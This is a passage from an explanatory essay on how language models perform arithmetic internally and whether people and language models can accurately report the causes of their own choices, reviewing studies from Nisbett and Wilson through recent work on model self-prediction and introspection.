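Each pair gives a point on a circle. As a increases, the point moves around the circle and returns to its start after T steps, while a itself keeps growing. Together they trace a generalised helix. The model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, a method Kantamneni and Tegmark call the "Clock" algorithm.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, with additional circles for periods 20 and 50. The model separately computes the remainder of the sum for each period. The table shows the calculation for 36 + 59, leaving out full turns of 360°.

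| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 5 |
| 20 | 288° | 342° | 270° | 15 |
| 50 | 259.2° | 64.8° | 324° | 45 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark's account uses the rows for 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus the straight-line sum 36 + 59 = 95. Goodfire's account uses all six rows. The last row already contains the answer, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on the period-100 circle, so a little noise could turn one into the other. They are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle.

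Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted activations for the right one. The correct answer's score rose by 8.34 with the real activations, by 7.21 with activations rebuilt from the helix, and by only 3.09 with activations rebuilt from a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, so having nine adjustable quantities does not by itself explain the result.

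In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token. The perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later ones turn it into an answer. How they build it is less clear. Adding angles requires multiplication, as in

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For the period of 10, this gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) ≈ −1, the cosine of 180°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses such identities but could not isolate the computation. They also accept that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

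Goodfire's longer paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into clusters, one for each period. Ablating them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other perceptron neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

The same neurons help the model answer questions about months. Asked what month comes six months after August, Llama first computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues patched activity from such questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never named a month. Even when Llama had answered a month question wrongly, patching often showed that it had computed the right sum but failed at the conversion. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (November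 2026) reported that fine-tuning Llama on month questions sharpened these circles, whether the training was ordinary or aimed at the circles themselves.

The team could also change the month in Llama's answer by setting the circles to another sum, but they had to enlarge them to about ten times their natural size. Goodfire calls its explanation "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The set of 28 is probably missing the neurons with the longest periods, since most of the fall to 86% came from sums of two large numbers.

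### One mechanism or three?

The two circle accounts agree on most points. Both study Llama-3.1-8B, and Feucht and colleagues identify neurons that do what Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe only in outline. The remaining difference concerns the helix for the sum, which had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to Llama's perceptrons, in which each neuron multiplies two signals together.

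Haiku's two paths translate fairly easily into circles. "Ends in 5" is a position on the circle with period 10, and "near 92" is a rough position on the circle with period 100 or along the line. Ameisen and colleagues call the helix account complementary to theirs for much the same reason. A transcoder trained to use few features would also tend to describe a circle as a set of separate positions, so the contrast between a lookup table and a rotation may partly come from the method. But some important features in Haiku, such as one for sums beginning with 9, do not fit these circles. A proper comparison would use the same methods to look for circles in Haiku and lookup features in Llama, which none of these studies did.

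A fourth account makes a uniform mechanism less likely. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that, in a wide range of models, separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds digits independently and in parallel. Handling each digit separately is closer to the way people write numbers than estimating size is, but the schoolbook method works out the digits one after another.

The accounts seem to describe related mechanisms at different levels of detail, though the models themselves may differ somewhat. The schoolbook explanation fits none of them well. Adding on the circles requires no separate carrying step, because a full turn of the period-10 circle drops the extra ten and the period-100 circle already includes it.

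### Counting the explanations that fit

Even with complete access to a network, several explanations of it may still fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" or "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for the team to search exhaustively for explanations that met the field's usual standards.

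They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that gave the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85 perfect ones. Each could be interpreted as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as one of the algorithms predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

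As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, which offers some hope for language models. But in a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

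Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that a useful explanation need not be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different quantities but make the same predictions. If an engineer wants to predict or control a model's answers, any explanation that lets them do so reliably may be good enough. That seems right for most practical purposes, and the two-path account of Haiku already predicts which features to suppress to change the last digit.

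If several accounts fit the evidence, it is harder to judge a self-report, because an account with a carry might be among them. Researchers can reject Haiku's explanation without identifying the exact algorithm, but they need a test that every algorithm with a carry would fail. Replacing the final digits 6 and 9 with a pair that doesn't produce a carry would be a good start.

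## How people explain their own choices

People may explain their own choices much as Haiku explained its addition, by giving a standard account. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) supported this view in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, where they reviewed other people's experiments and reported several small ones of their own.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The most famous of these experiments came about partly by accident, when Nisbett and Wilson tried to vary the smell of some clothes, which did not work, and noticed an effect of position instead. In what looked like a consumer survey, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left.

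Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why position had an effect, but they suggested that people looked from left to right and, out of a shopper's habit, put off choosing until they had seen more.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their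 mothers used it.

Some of them may have been right. If 20 students in 100 say "Tide" after the cue and 10 in 100 say it without the cue, about half of the 20 would have said it anyway, and nobody can tell which half. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who said so by the estimated number the cue had influenced. The result was zero for one expected word and 244% for another, which means that more than twice as many students reported being influenced as probably were.

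### Products, processes and common theories

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows better than any observer what he is attending to, feeling and intending, but they denied that he can observe the process that leads from a stimulus to a judgement. People are aware of the products of thought and infer the causes. For example, an acquaintance thought he knew how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name, because his uncle's surname had come to mind first. But the uncle's surname was also a product of thought, and he could not say how he had remembered it.

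According to Nisbett and Wilson, people infer the causes of their choices from theories that they mostly share with others in their culture. Under these theories, the weave of a stocking is a plausible reason for preferring it, but its place on a table is not. People's reports will therefore be correct when the real cause is plausible and comes easily to mind.

If this is right, people who were never in the experiment should guess the same causes as those who were. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had superb grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected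 each judgement. Observers who had not seen the file estimated how such details would affect their own judgements. The real effect of a detail was the average judgement of readers who saw it minus the average of those who did not.

| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
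| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and there the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Everyone knows that good grades are supposed to be a sign of intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate report is no evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess, which makes the comparison with observers a test for privileged access.

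### Critics and a replication

In *Limits on perception of cognitive processes* (1978), Smith and Miller replied that the theory could not be refuted as stated, because Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also argued that several of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that readers had access to the causes of their judgements.

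The original analysis looks fragile. Each correlation in the table compares only five averages, one for each detail, so a single detail can change it a lot. Averages also can't show whether the readers most influenced by the coffee reported the most influence. Since each reader judged only one version of the file, nobody knows how much any detail affected a particular reader.

In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) argued that Nisbett and Wilson's results could reflect demand characteristics, cues that let participants guess what the experimenter expects. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students read a distressing passage from a novel by John Updike. Of those whose version described a messy crib, 86% said the description had added to the emotional impact, although students who read a version without it were just as moved. Asking whether a description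 added something invites the answer yes. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged this possibility, and also that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Adair and Spinner also objected to the comparison with observers, since agreement between the two groups does not show that they reached their answers in the same way. A reader who remembers being impressed by the grades will give the same answer as an observer who assumes that grades impress people. The comparison can therefore miss real privileged access, but it is still a good safeguard against false positives.

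*On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity* (Beauvois and Cambon, 1997) repeated part of the study with 96 management students and three of the details. Half the students had to form an overall impression of the applicant, and the other half had to memorise as much of the file as they could. The correlation between reported and real effects was 0.25 in the impression group and 0.97 in the memorising group.

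The students who memorised the file and those who formed an impression gave similar reports, with a correlation of 0.85 between them, which suggests that memorising had not improved introspection. The groups differed more in their judgements than in their explanations: the students who formed an impression found the clumsy applicant nicer than the memorisers did. Beauvois and Cambon think that the memorisers had formed no opinion while reading, so they worked one out afterwards from the same common theories that they then used to explain it. If so, their reports could be almost perfectly accurate without any access to a hidden process.

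### Did the question have the wrong target?

*Telling Just What We Know*, published in *Philosophy* in December 2025, raises a different objection. It argues that the stocking case treats the psychological causes of a decision process as the target of introspection, when the proper target is the process itself. It adds that researchers have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back on the past.

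Part of this seems right. Suppose that the last pair felt softer to a shopper because she touched it last:

position → feels softer → chosen

If a woman choosing among identical pairs of stockings says she chose one because it felt softer, she has correctly reported a state that led to her choice. She is wrong that the pair was softer, and wrong to deny that its position mattered, but neither mistake shows that she misperceived what was going on in her mind.

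Nisbett and Wilson could accept most of this, since they already allowed that people know such intermediate results. The objection is more damaging to later writers who cite the stocking study as proof that introspection is generally untrustworthy. The objection doesn't make the shopper's answer about position correct, and an interviewer who asks why she chose that pair usually wants to know what made her prefer it to the others. Nisbett and Wilson also asked all their questions after the judgement, so their results don't tell us about people who think aloud while deciding.

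### Explanations from half a brain

The clearest cases of confabulation come from patients who researchers know lack the relevant information. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. If the patient then looks at a fixed point, a picture shown briefly to the left of it reaches only the right hemisphere, and a picture shown to the right reaches only the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people.

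In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

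The experimenters knew that the snow had prompted P.S. to choose the shovel. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, but it had seen the claw and could see that his left hand had chosen the shovel, and his explanation connected the two. He apparently did not notice that he was missing information, and he stated his explanation as fact. Someone can therefore explain an action fluently and sincerely without any information about its cause, so fluency and confidence are poor evidence of introspection.

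The case shows that a brain can produce such explanations, and that the person giving one may be unaware of making it up. Other people still have the connection that the operation removed, so the case does not show that they explain themselves in the same way.

### Choice blindness

Researchers rarely know that a healthy person's explanation is false. By 1987 the psychologist Peter White thought Nisbett and Wilson's original claim was untestable, partly because nobody had found a good way to separate the processes of thought from its products. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, describe how this line of research came to a halt. Their group at Lund University in Sweden had found another approach, asking people to explain choices they had not made.

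In the first published experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

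After the team excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, 354 swaps remained. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time, and an interview afterwards brought the total to at most 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The team then described the experiment to people who had shown no sign of noticing any swap and asked whether they would have spotted such a change, and 84% thought they would have.

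Most participants readily explained the choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had, so those reasons could not have led to the original choice. Others seemed to describe the original face. One, for example, praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices. A computer analysis of the words used by the 80 people in the 2006 study found very few differences.

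Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm, which would make even explanations of real choices suspect. People give similar explanations for choices they made and choices they only think they made, but this is weak evidence for that possibility. "She has nice eyes" may be the true reason for one choice and an invented reason for another, and no analysis of the wording could tell them apart.

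### Noticing and not saying

A participant who explains the wrong face may have noticed the swap and decided not to mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases among 64 people. In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and in the other, 23 chose between black-and-white faces. Everyone made 30 choices, of which the computer swapped eight. After each of these choices, the picture appeared alone for five seconds while a camera measured the participant's pupils, which widen with surprise. The participant then explained the choice. At the end, the team revealed the swaps and asked participants to find them on a sheet showing all 30 pairs.

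| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at the time | 185 (56%) | 110 (60%) |
| Unreported at the time, identified later | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |

The last row leaves out 11 trials with ambiguous remarks. In the photograph experiment, ten people never mentioned a swap during the trials, yet they later identified about as many swaps as everyone else. Nine of the ten had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. If they knew they had chosen the other picture, their invented reasons were insincere and so were not confabulation. Many people who reported only some of the swaps had at first suspected that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made an error.

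Pupils widened more on swapped trials than on unswapped ones, even when people did not report the swap at the time. Pupil size also did not predict which swaps people would report. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people can detect a mismatch but are reluctant to report it, and that this casts doubt on the general validity of choice blindness.

The evidence that people noticed more than they said is strong for the photographs, because 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changes before the team revealed them. The test with the sheet is less conclusive by itself. Someone who has just learned about the swaps could look at a pair, see which picture she prefers and infer that she had explained the other one. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences may have influenced the answers.

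The pupil measurements support a weaker conclusion. The most important trials are the swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. In the photograph experiment, only 16 such trials, from 11 people, had usable recordings. The widening on them was not statistically significant, but 16 trials are too few to rule out a response. In the face experiment, pupils did widen on such trials. People may have noticed those swaps and forgotten them, or their brains may have registered a mismatch that they were never aware of. Philip Pärnamets and colleagues had also found wider pupils on unreported swaps in 2023, and attributed them to mental effort without awareness. Wider pupils can show that information about the swap was present somewhere in the brain, but not that the person could have reported it.

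It is also doubtful that the result for photographs applies to the original experiment. Participants in the face experiment neither reported nor later identified 48 of the 184 swaps, about a quarter. In the Lund group's own computer experiments with faces, participants detected 32% and 37% of the swaps in total. People in the 2005 experiment had several chances to mention the swaps afterwards, and many were visibly surprised to learn of them. However, those who still denied noticing a swap at the end of the interview did not sort through the photographs, so the team may have missed some who would have recognised the swapped faces.

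When experimenters use a card trick to swap the option a person chose, the people who don't report the swap may well include some who missed it and some who noticed but stayed silent out of politeness. The proportions probably depend on how memorable the options are and how much people care about them. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of the swaps.

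People can also make the opposite error. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. They seem to judge whether they got what they chose partly by what their hand did, so a report of a mismatch does not always reflect a correct memory of the choice.

### Three ways to give a wrong explanation

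People can give a false explanation of a choice because they didn't notice a factor, noticed it but didn't report it, or misjudged whether it affected the choice. Experiments need a different control for each of these errors.

To show that people failed to notice a change, researchers have to rule out the possibility that they noticed it but didn't say so. George Goethals and Richard Reckman came close in a 1973 study that Nisbett and Wilson review. They recorded high-school students' opinions on busing, the practice of transporting children to different schools to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, a student working for the experimenters argued against each group's view and changed many students' opinions. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their first answers and warned them that their recall would be checked. Students who had favoured busing remembered,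 on average, having opposed it. They had good reason to answer correctly, so they probably did not realise that their opinions had changed.

Researchers can test whether people are keeping quiet by making it easy to speak up. In most choice-blindness experiments, participants who wanted to object had to interrupt the task and suggest that the experimenter had made a mistake or deceived them. A button labeled "this is not the one I chose" on every trial would remove much of the awkwardness, though it would also make people more watchful.

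People can be wrong about what caused their behavior even when they have noticed everything that happened and are willing to talk about it. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked around the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first watched him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped no one solve the problem. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord had not. Maier knew they were wrong because he had tested the two hints separately.

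Choice blindness is therefore less relevant to Nisbett and Wilson's claim than it first appears. Someone who notices every swap may still be wrong about why she chose a face. If she misses a swap, she has a false belief about which face she chose, so her explanation will be wrong even if she could have explained her real choice accurately. To test how well people can explain their choices, researchers need to measure what influences one person over many choices and compare it with what she says. Experiments of this kind have found some fairly accurate reports.

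## Reporting the weights behind a choice: people and language models

To find out what influences one person's choices, researchers can have her make the same kind of choice many times with different options. Suppose she is choosing between flats that differ in size and quietness, each scored from 0 to 1. The standard model gives each attribute a weight and predicts that she will take the option with the higher total value:

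V(option) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the option's score on an attribute, and each w is the weight she puts on that attribute. Suppose her weights are 60 for size and 30 for quiet. Flat A scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for quiet, so its value is 48 + 6 = 54. Flat B scores 0.4 for size and 0.9 for quiet, so its value is 24 + 27 = 51, and she takes flat A.

The researchers see only the choice and have to work backwards. A is 0.4 better on size and 0.7 worse on quiet, so her weight on size must be more than 1.75 times her weight on quiet. If she then turns down a flat that is 0.2 better on size and 0.5 worse on quiet, the ratio must be below 2.5. Further choices narrow the range. Since people are not perfectly consistent, researchers usually fit a curve in which the probability of choosing A rises with its advantage:

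P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B)))

They also ask her how much each attribute mattered and correlate her answers with the fitted weights. Unlike the job applicant study, this method gives a separate result for each person.

### Homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) used this design in five studies with a total of 1,144 people, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In the main task, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it later.

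Earlier studies assumed that everyone chooses by adding up weighted scores. Morris and colleagues also fitted three shortcuts: deciding by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that matters, and noting which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. People can combine some of these, which makes six methods in all. The full weighted sum best described only 40% of people.

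| | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who reported exactly the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Someone who decides by size alone can get a perfect correlation just by naming size. Such people made up about half the sample in the home studies, but leaving them out lowers the correlations only a little. People knew less about their method than about their weights, but they still identified it correctly two or three times as often as the one time in six expected from guessing.

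The result for the weights surprised experts. Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. The highest guess was 0.80, made by only three of them. Their average prediction for the method was 36%, which was almost exactly right.

### Observers who saw the same choices

A high correlation does not show where the knowledge came from. A person could look back over her choices and infer that size mattered, or assume that she cares about what most people care about. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each of a new group of observers all the choices one person had made in the main task, then asked the observer to report that person's weights and method. Observers could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the people who had made the choices could not.

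The observers' mean correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which is 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers'. The observers were also less likely to identify the right method. They had the same choices to work from and, on average, the same common beliefs about homes and films, so they should have done as well if the choosers had relied only on those. The choosers apparently had privileged access to further information about themselves. This test is harder than Nisbett and Wilson's because the observers in that study had not seen the applicant's file.

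The further information could come from what people already know about their tastes rather than from watching a choice happen. A woman who has known for years that she hates small homes could report a heavy weight on size without any access to how she made these 100 choices. Morris and colleagues argue against this explanation on the grounds that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging. Both findings are indirect evidence, and I would not expect either to identify someone who simply knows her own tastes. Morris and colleagues also propose a better test, which is to shift people's weights with a subtle visual cue and see whether they can report the change.

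These results are also consistent with the stocking study. Every attribute appeared in both the table and the questions, so nobody had to work out that traffic was a possible influence. The equivalent of the stockings' position would be the order in which the homes appeared, which was not among the nine attributes.

Other studies have found less accurate reports. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, asked people to choose among hypothetical high schools and found average correlations between 0.34 and 0.54 across four studies. Imprecise measurement probably explains part of the difference. In the first study, each person made only 14 choices, too few to estimate the weights exactly, so even simulated people with perfect knowledge of their weights averaged 0.79, compared with 0.52 for real people.

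Cash and Oppenheimer also calculated the correlation across people, one attribute at a time, which tests whether someone who reports caring unusually much about graduation rates really does. Morris and colleagues calculated it across attributes within each person, so correctly reporting that size matters more than the kitchen raises a person's correlation even if that is true of nearly everyone. The average of 0.80 is therefore less impressive by itself than it looks, and the comparison with observers matters more.

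### Random weights in a language model

With a language model, researchers can set the weights behind its choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made up tastes for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character judged the options on five attributes, with random weights from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The team then fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, using examples that never mentioned the weights.

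The models learned the tastes well, as the weights fitted to their new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the team showed the models a pair of options and asked only for the weights, so that they could not infer them from a choice they had already written. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to the fine-tuned models' choices.

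| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also fine-tuned on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' scores show that common sense barely helped in guessing the random weights. Training on correct reports also improved accuracy for 100 new characters whose tastes the team had not specified, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could explain some of that accuracy, because the models presumably also used it when choosing for these characters.

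A model that reports a weight of −80 for ceiling height might be monitoring its own comparison of two flats. It might instead have stored something like "Macbeth hates high ceilings" and used this both to choose for him and to answer questions about him. Or fine-tuning might have produced the choices and the description separately, so that the report is correct but does not depend on whatever drives the choices. Plunkett and colleagues say they do not know whether the models were introspecting.

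Their experiment also has no equivalent of Morris's observers, because the original models had not seen the 5,000 training choices. Another model might infer the weights from those choices just as accurately, as a simple regression can.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets this line of work more favourably. It cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues that trained only a single vector added to the model's activations. The vector made the model prefer risky options and also describe itself as risk-seeking. The paper concludes that such self-knowledge comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. Because one vector produced both the choices and the description, it is less likely that the model learned them separately. But a vector that pushed every answer towards risk could also produce both without the model monitoring its own states.

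### Models that predict themselves

An earlier experiment did include an observer trained on the same evidence. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, they asked a model to predict the second character of its answer if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". They fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour, and a different model, the observer, on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on new sets of prompts.

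| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could predict it, so the advantage cannot come from one model being more capable. Extra training data did not remove this advantage, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although the new training included no examples of predictions.

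Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out the word it would write and then finds its second letter. A person can do something similar by letting a name come to mind and spelling it. Such a prediction depends on the model's own internal state, so it counts as introspection, but it concerns what the model would answer, not why. It also has little practical use, because anyone can run the model and see its answer.

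The failures fit this explanation. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, a text too long to work out before answering. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

### A near twin as the observer

A model always resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and that alone can make it appear to have privileged access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

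They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that were otherwise almost the same. They measured its preference directly as

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. They also asked it questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model can introspect on its probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a near twin's.

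A model's answers matched another model's probabilities somewhat better when the two models were similar, but they had no extra advantage in matching its own. The correlations between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even though both usually favored the grammatical sentence. Song and colleagues got the same result when models chose between two words to continue a text. Some of the texts were nonsense, so there was no correct answer that could bring different models into agreement.

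The near twin is a better control than the very different models that Binder and colleagues compared. The questions are a weaker part of the design. "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" is a question about English, not about the model's own probabilities, and a sensible answer would draw on everything the model has learned about grammar. As with Haiku's explanation of addition, the answer may not have been a report on an internal state.

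So linguists should not treat a model's answers about grammar as measurements of the probabilities it uses to write. It is less clear whether a model could report those probabilities if it understood that it was being asked for them, and Song and colleagues allow that larger or closed models might do better. Repeating Binder's experiment with a near twin of Llama as the second model would help. If the twin predicted Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, Llama's advantage in predicting itself would come from similarity.

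### Classifiers that see only the input

Some researchers have tried to make the question unambiguous by having a model predict labels derived from its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues picked a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and sorted sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" into two groups by their position along it. They showed the model examples with their group labels and asked for the label of a new sentence. The model did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

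Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether the sentences alone were enough. They trained simple classifiers on the input word vectors, before any layer had processed them. For the direction along which activations varied most, these classifiers did at least as well as the model.

Ji-An and colleagues had also used a direction that separated ethical from unethical actions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before finding the direction, so the groups no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label.

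They found the same problem in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs, in which a prompt contradicts something the model knows, for instance by suggesting that the capital of France is Rome. Cases are sorted into three groups by how strongly the model's activations favour the answer it knows, and the model has to predict which group a case belongs to. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A classifier that was given only the input vectors for the country and the false answer was right 57% of the time.

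Like Morris's observers, the classifiers have only the outward evidence. When they do as well as the model, the model's success is not evidence of privileged access, though it may still have used such access. The shuffled labels are less informative than they seem, because even a model that could read all its activations would have difficulty identifying an arbitrary direction among thousands from a limited set of examples.

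Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. They require a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state. They test claims of this kind separately, using injected concepts. Binder's result does not meet their requirement, because a model can work out its next word without representing anything about how it did so.

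### Do choices and reports use the same parts?

The three explanations of Plunkett's result make different predictions about the inside of the model. If fine-tuning taught the choices and the descriptions separately, they should depend on different parts of the network. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family. They trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to each layer, and never trained on reports. The largest model learned to choose long before it could report:

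| Checkpoint | Choices and intended weights | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

When the team removed the adapter one layer at a time, the later version of the model was affected by removals five or six layers nearer the input than the earlier version was. They suggest that a model can report learned preferences only if it stores them early enough for the layers that produce the report to use them. Results from a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, support this. It reported poorly when the team trained all 40 layers, but much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers never produced this improvement.

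For the main comparison, Atkinson and colleagues trained small adapters for new characters on top of both versions of the largest model. This gave them 32 accurate reporters and 32 inaccurate ones, all of which chose well. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, put the estimates into two lists of numbers, c and r, and calculated

similarity = c · r / (|c| |r|)

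This measure is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and about 0 if the two lists are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate group, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate group.

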